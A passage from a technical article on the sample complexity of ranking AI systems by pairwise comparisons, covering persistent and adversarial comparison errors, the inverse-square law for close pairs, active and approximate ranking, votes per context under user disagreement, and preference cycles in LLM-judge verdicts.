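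*An Optimal Sorting Algorithm for Persistent Random Comparison Faults* (Geissmann, Leucci and colleagues, 2025) gives a method that reaches both limits in only order n log n time. If every pair has the same error rate, p must be below 1/4. If the evaluator knows only an upper bound on the error rates, that bound must be below 1/11. The method adds new systems in batches, doubling the length of the list each time. After each batch, it reorders systems locally to undo the extra misplacements.

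The neighbours in the running example, with an error rate of 0.4, are well outside these conditions. But the conditions have more to do with computing time than with how much can be learned from the answers. An older method by Braverman and Mossel looks for the ranking that best fits the answers. It also keeps the worst misplacement to order log n, and it doesn't require p to be below 1/4. It takes too long to run on long lists, but for eight systems a computer can check all 40,320 possible rankings.

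The guarantees are too loose to be useful for a list of eight systems. In the 2025 proof, the bound on a system's expected misplacement includes a constant larger than 300,000 positions, but a system in such a list can be at most seven positions out of place. The methods probably perform far better than their guarantees. In the 2017 experiments, an earlier method kept the worst misplacement to about order log n for error rates up to about 1/4, although the theory at the time covered only rates below 1/16.

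Some errors in tests of AI systems can persist when the test is repeated. If a system's replies have no randomness, rerunning a question produces the same answer. The same can happen when a service returns a stored reply instead of running the model again. A judge may also make the same mistake each time it sees a conversation, for example by reading a polite half-apology as giving in.

An evaluator can often turn persistent errors into independent ones by asking a new question instead of repeating the old one. In the running example, a new question gives A another chance to hold its answer. This doesn't help if the judge's mistake carries over to new questions, as a dislike of one system's style would. The results on persistent errors also assume that errors on different pairs are independent, which such a dislike would violate. A judge who dislikes D's style may be wrong about D against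 C, E and F all at once.

### False answers chosen to mislead

Random errors partly cancel out. In the worst case, errors don't cancel because the judge chooses to give false answers where they cause the most confusion. No error rate describes such a judge, so analyses usually assume that at most k answers are false and that these can come at any time.

An evaluator using ordinary comparisons can be certain that D ranks above E only after k + 1 answers in favour of D, since any k answers might all be false. A ranking of eight systems has seven pairs of neighbours, so the evaluator needs at least 7(k + 1) comparisons. Merge insertion needs at most 16(k + 1) + k if the evaluator repeats each comparison until one side has k + 1 answers. With k = 5, the two figures are 42 and 101.

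In *Sorting from Counterexamples*, Alon, Moran and Moran (2026) study a different kind of query, in which the evaluator proposes a complete ranking and the judge either confirms it or names two systems that are supposedly in the wrong order. An editor who publishes a leaderboard and waits for complaints is in much the same position. Confirmations are always true, but up to k of the objections may be false, and the evaluator doesn't know k. Alon and colleagues prove that ranking n systems takes on the order of n log n + nk proposals. Without false objections, the number grows as it does in ordinary sorting, and each false objection adds a number of proposals proportional to n.

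Their proof that false objections add so many proposals uses a circle of preferences: A above B, B above C, and so on down to H, and H above A. No ranking can satisfy all eight relations, so the judge can object to any proposed ranking by naming a relation it violates. Removing any one relation from the circle leaves a ranking that could be the true one, which gives eight candidates. An objection that names a relation is false only for the candidate made by removing that relation, so the evaluator can rule that candidate out only after hearing the objection k + 1 times. Ruling out seven of the eight therefore takes at least 7(k + 1) proposals.

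Many of these proposals are needed because each one must be a proper ranking. If the evaluator could submit a separate prediction for every pair, even when the predictions contradicted one another, on the order of n log n + k proposals would be enough. For proper rankings, the method in *Sorting from Counterexamples* keeps a weight on every possible ranking, proposes a kind of average of them, and then reduces the weight of those that an objection contradicts. It never discards a ranking, because the objection might be false. The bound is exact only up to constant factors, and the paper lists the best constants as an open question, so the bound gives no reliable number for eight systems.

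Errors do much more harm when a hostile judge chooses them than when they occur at random. If each comparison has a 40% chance of being wrong (p = 0.4), a study of 1,200 comparisons contains about 480 wrong answers, and merge insertion with early stopping still finds the right order at least 95% of the time. If the judge could choose which 480 answers to falsify, the evaluator would need at least 3,367 comparisons to be certain of the order.

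## Why closely matched systems take most of the tests

The closer two systems are, the more comparisons the evaluator needs to find out which is better. If the error rate were the same for every pair, every pair would take the same number of comparisons. In the running example, the gap Δ (the better system's win probability minus one half) is 0.44 for A and H but only 0.1 for A and B. The counts below are of binary comparisons.

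### The inverse-square law

Suppose the evaluator compares A with B m times and ranks the system with more wins higher. On average, A wins m/2 + mΔ comparisons, and chance typically moves that total up or down by about √m/2. With Δ = 0.1 and 25 comparisons, A's expected surplus over half is 2.5 wins and the typical chance deviation is also 2.5, so B often comes out ahead. With 100 comparisons, the surplus is 10 and the deviation is 5. The number of comparisons needed to reach a given ratio of surplus to deviation is proportional to 1/Δ².

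A short proof turns this into a guarantee. The majority can be wrong only if A wins k comparisons, where k is at most m/2. Any particular sequence of results with k wins for A has probability (½ + Δ)^k (½ − Δ)^(m−k), which is at most (¼ − Δ²)^(m/2) for such k. There are 2^m possible sequences, so the probability of a wrong majority is at most

2^m · (¼ − Δ²)^(m/2) = (1 − 4Δ²)^(m/2) ≤ exp(−2mΔ²)

To keep the error probability below an accepted level δ, m = ln(1/δ)/(2Δ²) comparisons are enough. Halving the gap Δ quadruples this number, while lowering δ tenfold, from 5% to 0.5%, raises it by only 77%.

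However the results are analysed, the number of comparisons needed grows at least in proportion to the inverse square of the gap between two systems. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) proves that when a statistical test uses m comparisons to tell a gap of Δ from an exact tie, its probabilities of a false alarm and a miss add up to at least ½ exp(−(9/4)mΔ²), for gaps up to 0.25. Keeping that sum to 10% takes at least 72 comparisons at Δ = 0.1 and about 1,790 at Δ = 0.02.

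### What the law means for eight systems

To confirm the order from A to H, the evaluator needs the majority of comparisons to favour the correct system in each of the seven neighbouring pairs. If the evaluator allows a total failure probability of 5%, each pair may fail with probability 0.05/7, or about 0.7%. The table gives the number of comparisons this takes when all neighbours are equally close.

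| Better system wins | Per pair, guaranteed bound | Per pair, normal approximation | All seven pairs, normal approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 62 | 32 | 220 |
| 60% | 247 | 144 | 1,010 |
| 55% | 988 | 594 | 4,160 |
| 52% | 6,177 | 3,746 | 26,200 |
| 51% | 24,708 | 15,000 | 105,000 |

The approximation treats the number of wins as normally distributed, which gives m = 6(¼ − Δ²)/Δ². The 6 is the square of 2.45, chosen because a normal variable falls more than 2.45 standard deviations below its mean 0.7% of the time. These figures are more realistic than the guaranteed ones, which are conservative for every m.

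If answers were never wrong, sixteen comparisons would be enough to sort the eight systems from scratch. At a 60% win rate, the evaluator needs about 1,000 comparisons to confirm an order already guessed correctly, and at 52%, about 26,000. Stopping each pair once one system has a clear lead reduces the average at 60% to about 455, but that number also roughly quadruples when the gap between the win rate and 50% halves.

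The gaps between neighbouring systems in a real ranking are rarely equal. Suppose D beats E only 52% of the time, while in every other neighbouring pair the better system wins 60% of the time. The evaluator then needs 3,746 comparisons for D and E, which is 81% of the total, and 864 for the other six pairs together. An evaluator who doesn't know which pair is close, and so runs 3,746 comparisons on every pair, would need about 26,200.

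### How close real systems are

For a single pair, Lee recommends n ≈ 2.63/Δ² comparisons, which gives a 90% chance of detecting the gap with a two-sided test at the 5% level. At a 60% win rate this is 263 comparisons, more than the 144 above, even though 144 comes with a smaller chance of error. Lee's formula requires more because its test must also avoid finding a difference where none exists, while taking the majority always produces a winner, even between two identical systems.

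Lee applied the formula to 34 pairs of models on Arena, each with at least 200 votes that were not ties. The median gap was 0.32, which requires 26 votes. But six pairs had gaps of 0.10 or less, and their median gap of 0.072 requires 506 votes. On MT-Bench, which uses a fixed set of questions, three of 15 pairs were this close, and their median gap of 0.037 requires 1,878 votes. On BigCodeArena, where people compare code they can run, 41% of comparisons had gaps of 0.10 or less.

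An evaluator doesn't know the gap between two systems before testing. Lee suggests estimating it from a pilot of 30 to 100 comparisons. In Lee's example, a system wins 56% of 50 pilot votes, so the evaluator needs about 731 votes in total. That estimate is very rough, because the standard error of a win rate from 50 votes is about seven percentage points. The true gap could easily be zero or twice the gap measured in the pilot.

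### Ranking by the share of wins

The active ranking algorithm of Heckel and colleagues doesn't need to know any gaps in advance. It ranks systems by their chance of beating a random opponent, known as the Borda score after Jean-Charles de Borda, who wrote about voting in the 18th century:

τ_i = (1/(n − 1)) · Σ_{j≠i} P(i beats j)

In the running example the scores are 0.81 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.64 for C, 0.55 for D, 0.45 for E, 0.36 for F, 0.27 for G and 0.19 for H. To find the top three, the algorithm works in rounds:

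1. Compare every unsettled system once with a randomly chosen opponent and update its share of wins.
2. Sort the unsettled systems by their shares.
3. Calculate a margin for round t, α_t = √(ln(125n ln(1.12t)/δ)/t). With probability at least 1 − δ, every share stays within this margin of the true score in every round.
4. Put a system in the top three if its share exceeds the fourth-highest by more than 4α_t. Put it in the lower group if its share is below the third-highest by more than 4α_t.
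5. Stop testing the systems just placed, reduce the number of open places accordingly and start the next round.

Settled systems can still serve as opponents. The margin in step 4 is 4α_t because each of the two shares can be off by up to α_t, and the system that appears to be fourth may not be the true fourth, which can add an error of up to 2α_t. With more than two groups, a system in a middle group has to clear the margin both above and below.

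For each system, let g_i be the difference between its Borda score and the nearest score outside its group. Heckel and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm finds the right groups with at most

constant · ln(n/δ) · Σ_i ln(2 ln(2/g_i))/g_i²

comparisons. They also proved a lower bound of

constant · ln(1/(2δ)) · Σ_i 1/g_i²

on the average number that any method needs if it has to work for all win rates between 1/8 and 7/8. The lower bound applies when the actual win rates lie between 3/8 and 5/8. Apart from the constants and the logarithms, both bounds are the same sum over systems of inverse squared score differences.

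For the top three of the eight systems, the sum is 327. C and D contribute 114 each because they are on either side of the boundary, while H contributes 5. A fixed plan can't adjust for this difference and has to test every system as thoroughly as C and D, so its figure is 8 × 114, or about 910, before logarithmic factors.

The number of comparisons also depends heavily on the constants in the margin. If every share of wins equalled its expected value, finding the full order of A to H at δ = 0.05 would take about 225,000 comparisons with the margin above. Heckel and colleagues call their constants conservative and used a much smaller margin in simulations, which would reduce the total to about 9,400. Merge insertion with early stopping takes about 810 on average, but it requires knowing in advance that the better system in each neighbouring pair has at least a 60% chance of winning a comparison.

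*Interestingness First Classifiers* (2025), a paper on choosing unusual but useful classification rules, compared active ranking with simply counting wins. It also found that active ranking left many pairs unresolved and did not save many queries. With 8 to 256 comparisons, active ranking's estimates of the Borda scores were about as accurate as those from counting wins. Those budgets are probably too small for the algorithm to settle the positions of many systems, so the result doesn't contradict the theory, but it does show how little the theory guarantees at that scale.

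### What the Bradley–Terry assumption saves

Under the Bradley–Terry model, comparing A with F also provides some information about how A compares with B. But Heckel and colleagues showed that assuming the model reduces the number of comparisons needed by at most a logarithmic factor when no win rate is close to 0 or 1. The same is true of the Thurstone model, which uses the normal distribution instead of the logistic function.

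They proved that even methods that can rely on the Bradley–Terry model being true need at least c · ln(1/(2δ)) · Σ 1/g_i² comparisons on average, which is the same sum as before with a different constant. Active ranking doesn't assume the model and needs only logarithmic factors more. They also showed that every possible set of Borda scores can occur under the model, so assuming it doesn't exclude the hard cases.

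The constant c depends on how extreme the win rates are. For the Bradley–Terry model, it is 0.164 if all the win rates lie between 3/8 and 5/8, and 0.07 if they lie between 1/4 and 3/4. In the running example, where A beats H 94% of the time, c is about 0.0012, which gives a lower bound of three comparisons. The counting argument already gives a lower bound of sixteen, so the theorem places no useful limit on how many comparisons assuming the model could save for these eight systems.

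The model helps a great deal when some comparisons are nearly certain. If the better system always wins, the best system, A, beats every other system, and the second best, B, beats all except A. Their records differ only when they meet each other, so comparing them with other random opponents doesn't help determine which is better. Heckel and colleagues note that active ranking needs on the order of n² log n comparisons to find the best system in this case, while a method based on sorting needs on the order of n log n.

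Heckel and colleagues ran simulations with ten systems. Active ranking needed fewer comparisons than two algorithms designed for models like Bradley–Terry when the most one-sided win rate was moderate, but more when it was very close to 1. When they replaced a fraction of the win rates with random numbers, so that the model no longer held, active ranking still succeeded, but the other two algorithms failed much more often.

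Real votes also depart from the statistical model's predictions, most of all between closely related systems. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.8 million Arena votes and compared each pair's results with those predicted from the two models' strengths. Between versions of the same model, the log-odds of winning were 1.37 times as large as predicted (95% interval 1.20 to 1.76). For instance, yi-large-preview had a predicted 55% chance of beating yi-large, but it won 65% of their 229 decisive votes.

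When the gap is small, multiplying the log-odds by 1.37 multiplies the gap by about the same factor, which cuts the number of decisive votes needed by almost half. Ties offset some of this saving, because voters call them 44% of the time between versions of one model and 35% of the time between unrelated models. A newer data set with far fewer votes gave an estimate in the same direction, but its interval for versions included no effect. A developer who wants to know how many tests will separate a new version from the old one would do better to measure the gap directly than to calculate it from a leaderboard.

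### Gaps between neighbours

Comparing systems with random opponents is also inefficient when direct comparisons are informative. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (Ren, Liu and Shroff, 2019) therefore measures difficulty by direct win rates. It assumes a single true order in which the better system wins more than half of its comparisons with any worse one, a condition called weak stochastic transitivity. Strong stochastic transitivity adds that if A ranks above B and B above C, A beats C at least as often as A beats B and at least as often as B beats C. The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions.

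Under the strong condition, a system's closest rival is always one of its neighbours in the ranking. If Δ_i is the gap between system i and that rival, the number of comparisons needed for the full order is, up to a constant factor,

Σ_i (1/Δ_i²) · (ln ln(1/Δ_i) + ln(n/δ))

Ren and colleagues proved this as an upper bound for their own method and as a lower bound for any method that doesn't know the gaps, under mild conditions on δ or on how much the gaps vary. The lower bound still holds for methods that know the results follow the Bradley–Terry model.

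Ranking by Borda score can take many more comparisons than ranking by head-to-head win rates. Suppose the better system wins 60% of the time in every pair, however far apart the two are. A and B then have the same record against C to H, so their Borda scores differ by 0.2/7, or about 0.03, while their win rates against each other, 60% and 40%, differ by 0.2. By the inverse-square law, the smaller difference takes 49 times as many comparisons to detect. Ren and colleagues calculate that active ranking needs on the order of n³ log n comparisons in this situation, whereas their own bound grows as n log n.

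This is consistent with active ranking being nearly optimal, because that result concerns methods that must also work when systems beat each other in a circle and no transitive order exists. An evaluator who assumes a transitive order can use far fewer tests by comparing neighbours directly. In the running example, the Borda scores of neighbours differ by 0.08 to 0.10, so by the same law the number of tests would fall roughly four- to sevenfold.

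The method of Ren and colleagues builds on the backtracking search of Feige and colleagues, which needs a known minimum gap. For each system it inserts, the method guesses the gap and runs the search with only as many comparisons as that guess requires. If the guess is too large, the search will, with high probability, either find the right place or return "unsure". After an "unsure", the method tries again with a smaller guess. If each guess is half the previous one, each attempt uses about four times as many comparisons as the last, and the final attempt uses roughly three-quarters of all the comparisons. The search places systems with distant neighbours in the early attempts, so only those with close neighbours need the later, longer ones.

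In simulations with gaps of about 0.1 and δ = 0.01, this method used fewer comparisons than active ranking and several versions of the older search. But Ren and colleagues leave open whether their bound is the best possible when strong transitivity fails.

Asking the judge about more systems at once doesn't remove the inverse-square law either. Ren and colleagues show that, under the extension of the Bradley–Terry model to larger sets, having the judge pick the best of several systems takes the same order of queries in the worst case as comparing pairs. *Learning a Ranking from Human Feedback in Log-Concave Random Utility Models* (2026) lets every query return a complete ranking, but in the worst case the number of queries still grows as (V/ε²) ln(1/δ), where V measures the noise and ε is the smallest difference in strength that matters. Each complete ranking compares D with E only once,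 so if these two are nearly equal, the evaluator needs many rankings.

### Settling for less than an exact order

If close pairs take most of the tests, the obvious way to run fewer tests is to leave some of those pairs unresolved. The table gives the sum of inverse squared Borda differences for four goals in the running example. The sums leave out constants and logarithms, so only their ratios are meaningful.

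| Goal | Sum | Share of the full-order figure |
|---|---|---|
| Full order | 1,151 | 100% |
| Best system | 401 | 35% |
| Top three, in any order | 327 | 28% |
| Top three, one wrong member allowed | 76 | 7% |

Finding the best system takes more tests than finding the top three because A and B have closer Borda scores than C and D. A and B account for 82% of the sum for finding the best system, while C and D account for 70% of the sum for finding the top three.

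The last row uses a bound from *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Heckel, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2018). The paper's algorithm selects the top k systems but is allowed to get up to h of them wrong. It looks for k − h systems that are clearly better than n − k − h others, then fills the remaining h places with whichever systems look best so far. With k = 3 and h = 1, it needs two systems that clearly beat four others. The two left over can be C and D, so it never has to determine which of them is better.

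When scores are evenly spread, allowing h mistakes reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of about h. The 2018 paper tested this on data modelled on a survey in which New Yorkers compared 263 environmental proposals. The number of comparisons needed to find the top 35 fell roughly in proportion to h. The saving is smaller if many systems near the boundary are almost equal. The paper describes an artificial example in which guessing at random among these borderline systems would do much better than the algorithm.

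*Optimal Top-k Identification from Pairwise Comparisons* (Goldberger and Rudi, 2026) presents an algorithm for finding an exact top-k list under a model with one strength per system. The algorithm learns during testing how to divide comparisons among the pairs, and its average number of comparisons approaches the theoretical minimum as δ goes to zero. This guarantee doesn't establish how the algorithm performs at δ = 5%.

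An evaluator can also set a tolerance ε and accept any order in which no system is ranked above one that beats it more than ½ + ε of the time. Ren and colleagues cite methods that need on the order of n ln(n/δ)/ε² comparisons to do this, under strong transitivity and one further condition. If each system beats the next one down 52% of the time, and the evaluator accepts either order for pairs in which the better system wins less than 55% of the time, the inverse-square term falls by a factor of 6.25. Ren and colleagues suggest running an exact and an approximate method side by side and stopping when either finishes, which takes at most twice as many comparisons as running only the one that needs fewer.

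Allowing ties in the ranking also reduces the number of comparisons. In the example where D beats E 52% of the time, reporting the two as tied leaves six pairs to order, which takes 864 of the original 4,610 comparisons. The evaluator still has to run enough comparisons between D and E to see that they are close.

Letting the judge call ties in single verdicts can reduce the number of questions even further. If the judge calls a tie on the 90% of questions where A and B behave alike and the evaluator ignores those ties, 144 decisive comparisons take about 1,430 questions. If the judge flips a coin on those questions, the evaluator needs 15,000. G and H give in more often, so they behave differently on 48% of questions, and about 300 questions are enough. The best systems are therefore the hardest to tell apart by this property, because they rarely fail.

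### How many comparisons make a ranking stable

Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, tested how quickly rankings stabilise. They used the stored outputs of nine models that detect toxic comments (the Jigsaw data set), eight that classify the sentiment of film reviews and six that rewrite texts. For each pair of models they drew between 10 and 1,000 comparisons at random, fitted a Bradley–Terry ranking and measured how far it differed from a ranking based on 100,000 comparisons per pair. They repeated this 100 times for each number of comparisons.

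They settled on 12m log m comparisons per pair for m models, which gave stable results on all three data sets. With natural logarithms, that is about 237 per pair for nine models, or 8,500 in total. For eight systems it would be 200 per pair, or 5,600 in total. That is close to the 207 per pair needed for the majority to be right on all 28 pairs with probability 0.95 when every error rate is 0.4.

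The agreement is partly luck, because Levtsov and Ustalov chose the multiplier 12 by trial and error, and their formula includes the number of models but not the gap between them. If the better of two neighbouring systems wins 52% of the time, it will win a majority of 200 comparisons only 71% of the time. Two of the Jigsaw models had estimated strengths of 0.083 and 0.082, which implies a win rate of about 50.3%. Ordering that pair reliably would take about 160,000 comparisons, though this figure is very rough because the strengths are rounded. Even the reference ranking may therefore have had them in the wrong order.

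A stable ranking can also be wrong. In one version of the Jigsaw test, the model with the more confident correct output won each comparison. XGBoost, the least accurate of the nine models, came first because it output only 0 or 1. The resulting Bradley–Terry ranking had a correlation of −0.23 with the ranking by accuracy, and more comparisons under the same rule would not have corrected it.

When Levtsov and Ustalov rounded all outputs to 0 or 1, this advantage disappeared, but 88% of the comparisons became ties. Ties don't help to separate two models, so the Bradley–Terry ranking needed many more comparisons to settle. Rankings by accuracy and similar overall scores did not change. Ties did less harm in the text-rewriting data, where Levtsov and Ustalov added them artificially. With up to half of the results turned into ties, the ranking still had a correlation of 0.8 with the ranking by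 average scores.

Levtsov and Ustalov also compared three simulated models that answered at random. Each had an accuracy of 0.5, but the Bradley–Terry ranking consistently favoured one of them. They conclude that pairwise comparison is unsuitable for nearly identical models. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that a Bradley–Terry ranking, like merge insertion, puts tied systems in an order.

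## When prompts and users disagree about the order

More comparisons of D with E can settle which is better only if the same system is better for every prompt and user. D may hold its answers more firmly on arithmetic and E on medicine, or some users may prefer D's replies and others E's. An evaluator who wants a single ranking then needs a rule for combining results from different contexts (combinations of user and task, or single prompts), and two reasonable rules can give opposite orders. The counts below are of binary comparisons ("votes") and of the contexts in which the evaluator collects them.

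### Votes and averages

Leaving aside the strengths used so far, suppose A and B each have a score from 0 to 1 (called utility in the literature) for how firmly they hold correct answers. A scores 0.3 higher than B on arithmetic questions, which make up 70% of the test, and 0.9 lower on medical questions, which make up the other 30%. A's average score minus B's is 0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.9 = −0.06, so B is better on average.

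Under a Bradley–Terry model, the votes in each context depend on the difference in utility there:

P(A wins) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(u_A − u_B))

The slope β sets how strongly a difference in utility affects the votes. With a slope of 5, A wins 82% of the votes on arithmetic and 1% of those on medicine, or about 58% overall, so A wins the vote although B has the higher average. B's lead on medicine is three times A's lead on arithmetic, but because a vote share cannot exceed 100%, B's margin in votes on medicine is only about one and a half times A's margin on arithmetic.

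Both results are correct. The vote share is the chance that A wins in a randomly chosen context, while average utility also accounts for how much A wins or loses by. An evaluator who worries about rare but severe failures has a reason to prefer the average. Both measures also depend on the mix of contexts. If arithmetic made up more than 75% of the test, A would have the higher average as well.

Aiyer and Shao take average utility as the goal, without arguing that it is the right one, and ask how many votes per context an evaluator needs to rank systems by it.

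### Why one vote per context is not enough

With one vote in each context, adding contexts only makes the estimate of A's vote share more precise. In the original example, A wins 57.6% of the votes although B has the higher average. A would win the same share if it were better by 0.061 in every context, and then A would have the higher average. Both cases produce independent votes that each favour A with probability 57.6%, so no analysis can tell them apart. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Many votes from one user would reveal that user's utilities, but single votes from unidentified users with different preferences don't reveal theirs.

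A second vote in every context distinguishes these two cases. The two votes agree 78% of the time in the original example, but only 51% if A is slightly better everywhere. However, Aiyer and Shao proved that for any number of votes per context, other pairs of cases still look identical but have opposite orders.

The proof starts from the probability p that A wins a vote in a given context. Any sequence of d votes with w wins for A has probability p^w (1 − p)^(d−w), a polynomial of degree d in p. The data can therefore determine only the averages of p, p², ..., p^d over all contexts. The utility difference is log(p/(1 − p))/β, which is not a polynomial in p, so two populations can have the same d averages but different average utility differences.

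The difference that can go undetected in this way shrinks geometrically as d grows. To detect gaps in average utility as small as ε, the evaluator needs d to be at least of order log(1/ε). For a slope of 5 and a gap of 0.06, the bound implies that one or two votes per context are too few, whatever method the evaluator uses.

### How many votes per context

The obvious method estimates the utility difference in each context by maximum likelihood, choosing the value that makes the observed votes most probable, and then averages the estimates. Since utilities lie between 0 and 1, it limits each estimate to between −1 and 1. Aiyer and Shao show that in the worst case this method needs at least order 1/ε² votes per context.

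In the paper's hard case, A is better by 1, the maximum possible difference, for slightly more than a third of users and worse by 0.5 for the rest. Estimates for the first group can be too low but never too high, so on average they are too low by an amount of order 1/√d. For the other users, errors in the two directions nearly cancel. The overall average is therefore too low, and B can rank above A even though A is better on average. Adding contexts doesn't reduce this bias.

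Removing the limit creates a different problem. If A wins W of d votes, the estimate is log(W/(d − W))/β, which is infinite when the votes are unanimous. Aiyer and Shao replace it with

(H_W − H_(d−W)) / β

where H_k = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/k and H_0 = 0. These sums are called harmonic numbers. For three wins out of four, the harmonic difference is 0.83, compared with log 3 = 1.10. For four out of four it is 2.08 instead of infinity.

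The correction works because of a series for the log-odds:

log(p/(1 − p)) = Σ (p^k − (1 − p)^k)/k, summed over k = 1, 2, 3, …

The expected value of the harmonic difference is exactly the sum of the first d terms. The missing terms shrink geometrically as d grows, so order log(1/ε) votes per context are enough, which matches the lower bound. Aiyer and Shao also give a method that keeps the limited estimates but replaces each one with a corrected value from a precomputed table. This method also needs order log(1/ε) votes per context, but its guarantee requires more contexts.

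Their last method uses a random number of votes in each context. In the series, p^k is the probability that A wins the first k votes, so the evaluator can estimate each term directly from the votes. Most contexts get only a few votes, so the method gives later terms extra weight to make up for how rarely it reaches them. The maximum number of votes per context is still of order log(1/ε), but the expected number stays constant as ε shrinks. With the paper's experimental settings, the expected number is below 2.4 for a slope of 1, and more than half of the contexts need only one vote. For a slope of 5, the same formula gives an average of up to 5.7.

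Aiyer and Shao tested the methods on five simulated models with strongly opposed user preferences and a slope of 1. The table shows how many votes per context each method needed before its expected scores were in the right order.

| Method | Worst case | Gap of 0.015 | Gap of 0.002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | At least order 1/ε² | 512 | 24,576 |
| Table of corrections | Order log(1/ε) | 12 | 16 |
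| Harmonic correction | Order log(1/ε) | 4 | 12 |
| Random number of votes | Constant on average | 1.8 on average, at most 4 | 2.2 on average, at most 12 |

For gaps of 0.02 or more, one vote per context was enough for every method except the table of corrections, which still needed 12.

But the worst case is a poor guide to individual cases. In the example with arithmetic and medicine, the plain average needs nine votes per context to put B ahead, while the harmonic correction needs 24. The plain average does better here because its errors favour B. Whenever B wins all the votes on a medical question, the plain average records a lead of 1 instead of 0.9.

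### How many contexts

For M systems, the harmonic and randomised methods also need on the order of (M/ε²) log(M/δ) contexts, each with votes comparing one system with a common reference system. The number of contexts follows the same inverse-square law as the number of votes.

Collecting more votes on each question can't make up for sampling too few questions. In the example, an evaluator who knew the exact utility difference on every sampled question would still need about 230 questions to put B ahead with 95% probability, because the share of medical questions in the sample varies by chance. Fixing that share at 30% in advance would remove this error, but the evaluator would need to know already which kinds of question matter.

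Aiyer and Shao grouped the prompts from about 140,000 Arena votes into 30 clusters and fitted Bradley–Terry strengths separately in each. They converted the strengths of five models into utilities, with average gaps of 0.005 between neighbouring models. With Arena's own mix of prompts, one vote per context was enough for every method except the table of corrections, which needed 16.

They then looked for the mix of clusters that would most distort the plain average. Each cluster's share could change by up to a factor of five, but the models' average utilities had to stay the same. At or near this extreme mix, the plain average needed 96 votes per context and the harmonic correction needed four. Mixes up to 80% of the way from Arena's to the extreme one still needed only one vote.

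This is encouraging for leaderboards that collect single votes, but the test was mild. It used a slope of 1, so even the largest possible difference in utility would produce only a 73% vote share. Over that range, vote share is almost linear in utility, so votes and average utility seldom disagree about the order. A slope of 5 would make disagreement much more likely.

Calling a number of votes per context "enough" also assumes an unlimited number of contexts. With the extreme mix and 32 votes per context, the harmonic correction found the right order of the five models in 60% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in 99.95% with a million contexts, or 32 million votes. The randomised method needed ten million contexts, or roughly 23 million votes, to be about as reliable. The plain average found the right order in 3% of simulations with 100,000 contexts and in none with more. By comparison,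 Arena's data from January 2024 contained 240,000 votes.

### A known slope and independent repeats

These results assume that the slope is known and is the same for everyone. The harmonic correction can rank systems without knowing the slope, because β only rescales all the estimates, but the evaluator needs it to choose the number of votes. With s = 1/(1 + e^−β), the bias of the estimate is at most

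2s^(d+1) / (β(d + 1)(1 − s))

The proof requires a bias below ε/8. For a gap of 0.06, that takes 13 votes per context if the slope is 1 and about 430 if the slope is 5. The second figure is very conservative, since the example needs only 24, but it shows how much the constant in "order log(1/ε)" can vary.

The assumption that everyone has the same slope is harder to defend. A user who votes for A 90% of the time may like A much better, or may like it slightly better and judge very consistently. Repeated votes measure only the slope multiplied by the utility difference, so they cannot separate the two. If the slope on arithmetic were 7 instead of 5, with the utilities unchanged, A would come out ahead even after unlimited votes in every context. In a graded comparison, the judge at least rates the size of the difference directly.

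Repeated votes also have to be independent. A person who has just preferred A's reply will probably prefer it again when shown the same two replies. If every later vote copied the first, 24 votes would contain no more information than one, and the harmonic correction would put A ahead again. The evaluator can let the result vary by generating fresh replies to the same question, but the user may still remember the earlier choice.

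Existing data rarely include such repeats. Arena's 240,000 votes came from about 90,000 users, fewer than three each on average, and a user's votes may be on different tasks. A language model can judge the same pair of replies any number of times, but the variation in its verdicts may depend more on its sampling settings than on how much better one reply is.

### Cycles

Majority votes can also fail to produce a consistent ranking when users disagree. Suppose a third of users rank the systems A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds of users then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. Every ranking contradicts at least one of these majorities. An evaluator can still rank by average utility or Borda score, since both give each system a single number, but that ranking also contradicts a majority.

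Cycles can also arise by chance. In the running example, where the true order has no cycles, comparing A, B and C once per pair produces a cycle 22% of the time. With three identical systems, this happens 25% of the time. A cycle from one vote per pair is therefore weak evidence that users really disagree.

Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, counted cycles in the verdicts of four language models that compared eight systems' summaries of 30 documents. Each judge voted three times on each pair. For coherence, 0.8% to 4.1% of triples of systems formed cycles, depending on the judge. Because eight systems form 56 triples per document, even these low rates left between a third and half of the documents with at least one cycle. For fluency, one judge produced cycles on two thirds of the documents.

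In the worst case, 17 of the 56 triples for one document formed cycles. The maximum for eight systems is 20, according to a formula that Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) use in *Can LLMs Rank?* to measure a judge's consistency. If s_i is the number of systems that system i beats, then

number of cycles = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ s_i(s_i − 1)/2

Dividing by the maximum and subtracting the result from 1 gives the coefficient of consistency, which is 0.15 for that document. The evaluator can calculate it from the votes already collected.

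Gupta and Kumar also tried to repair the rankings by reversing as few comparisons as possible until no cycles remained. The repaired rankings were not consistently closer to human rankings than those produced by counting wins. Gupta and Kumar conclude that the cycles are scattered noise, most common where summaries differ only slightly. Pokharel and colleagues note that *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), which compared models with similar win rates and models with very different ones, also found more cycles between models of similar quality.

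A judge can be unreliable even if its answers never form a cycle. Pokharel and colleagues describe a judge that picks a random order for each run and answers every comparison according to it. It has no cycles, but its rankings change completely from one run to the next. In their tests on prioritising homeless people for housing and patients for emergency care, Llama had the fewest cycles, but Qwen's rankings changed least between runs.

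Cycles from real disagreement are easier to find when the "voters" measure different things. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) treats measures such as accuracy, running time and output length as voters that rank language models, and finds at least one cycle in 51 of 57 subjects of the MMLU knowledge test. But the search tried every combination of three out of six measures, so it was likely to find a cycle somewhere. It also combined speed with accuracy, which an evaluator ranking by a single property would not do.

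### What cycles cost

When cycles are possible, the evaluator can't save comparisons the way sorting methods do, by inferring some results from others. Dey (2016), in *Query Complexity of Tournament Solutions*, worked out how many pairs an evaluator has to compare to pick winners without such inferences, assuming each comparison correctly shows which system the majority prefers.

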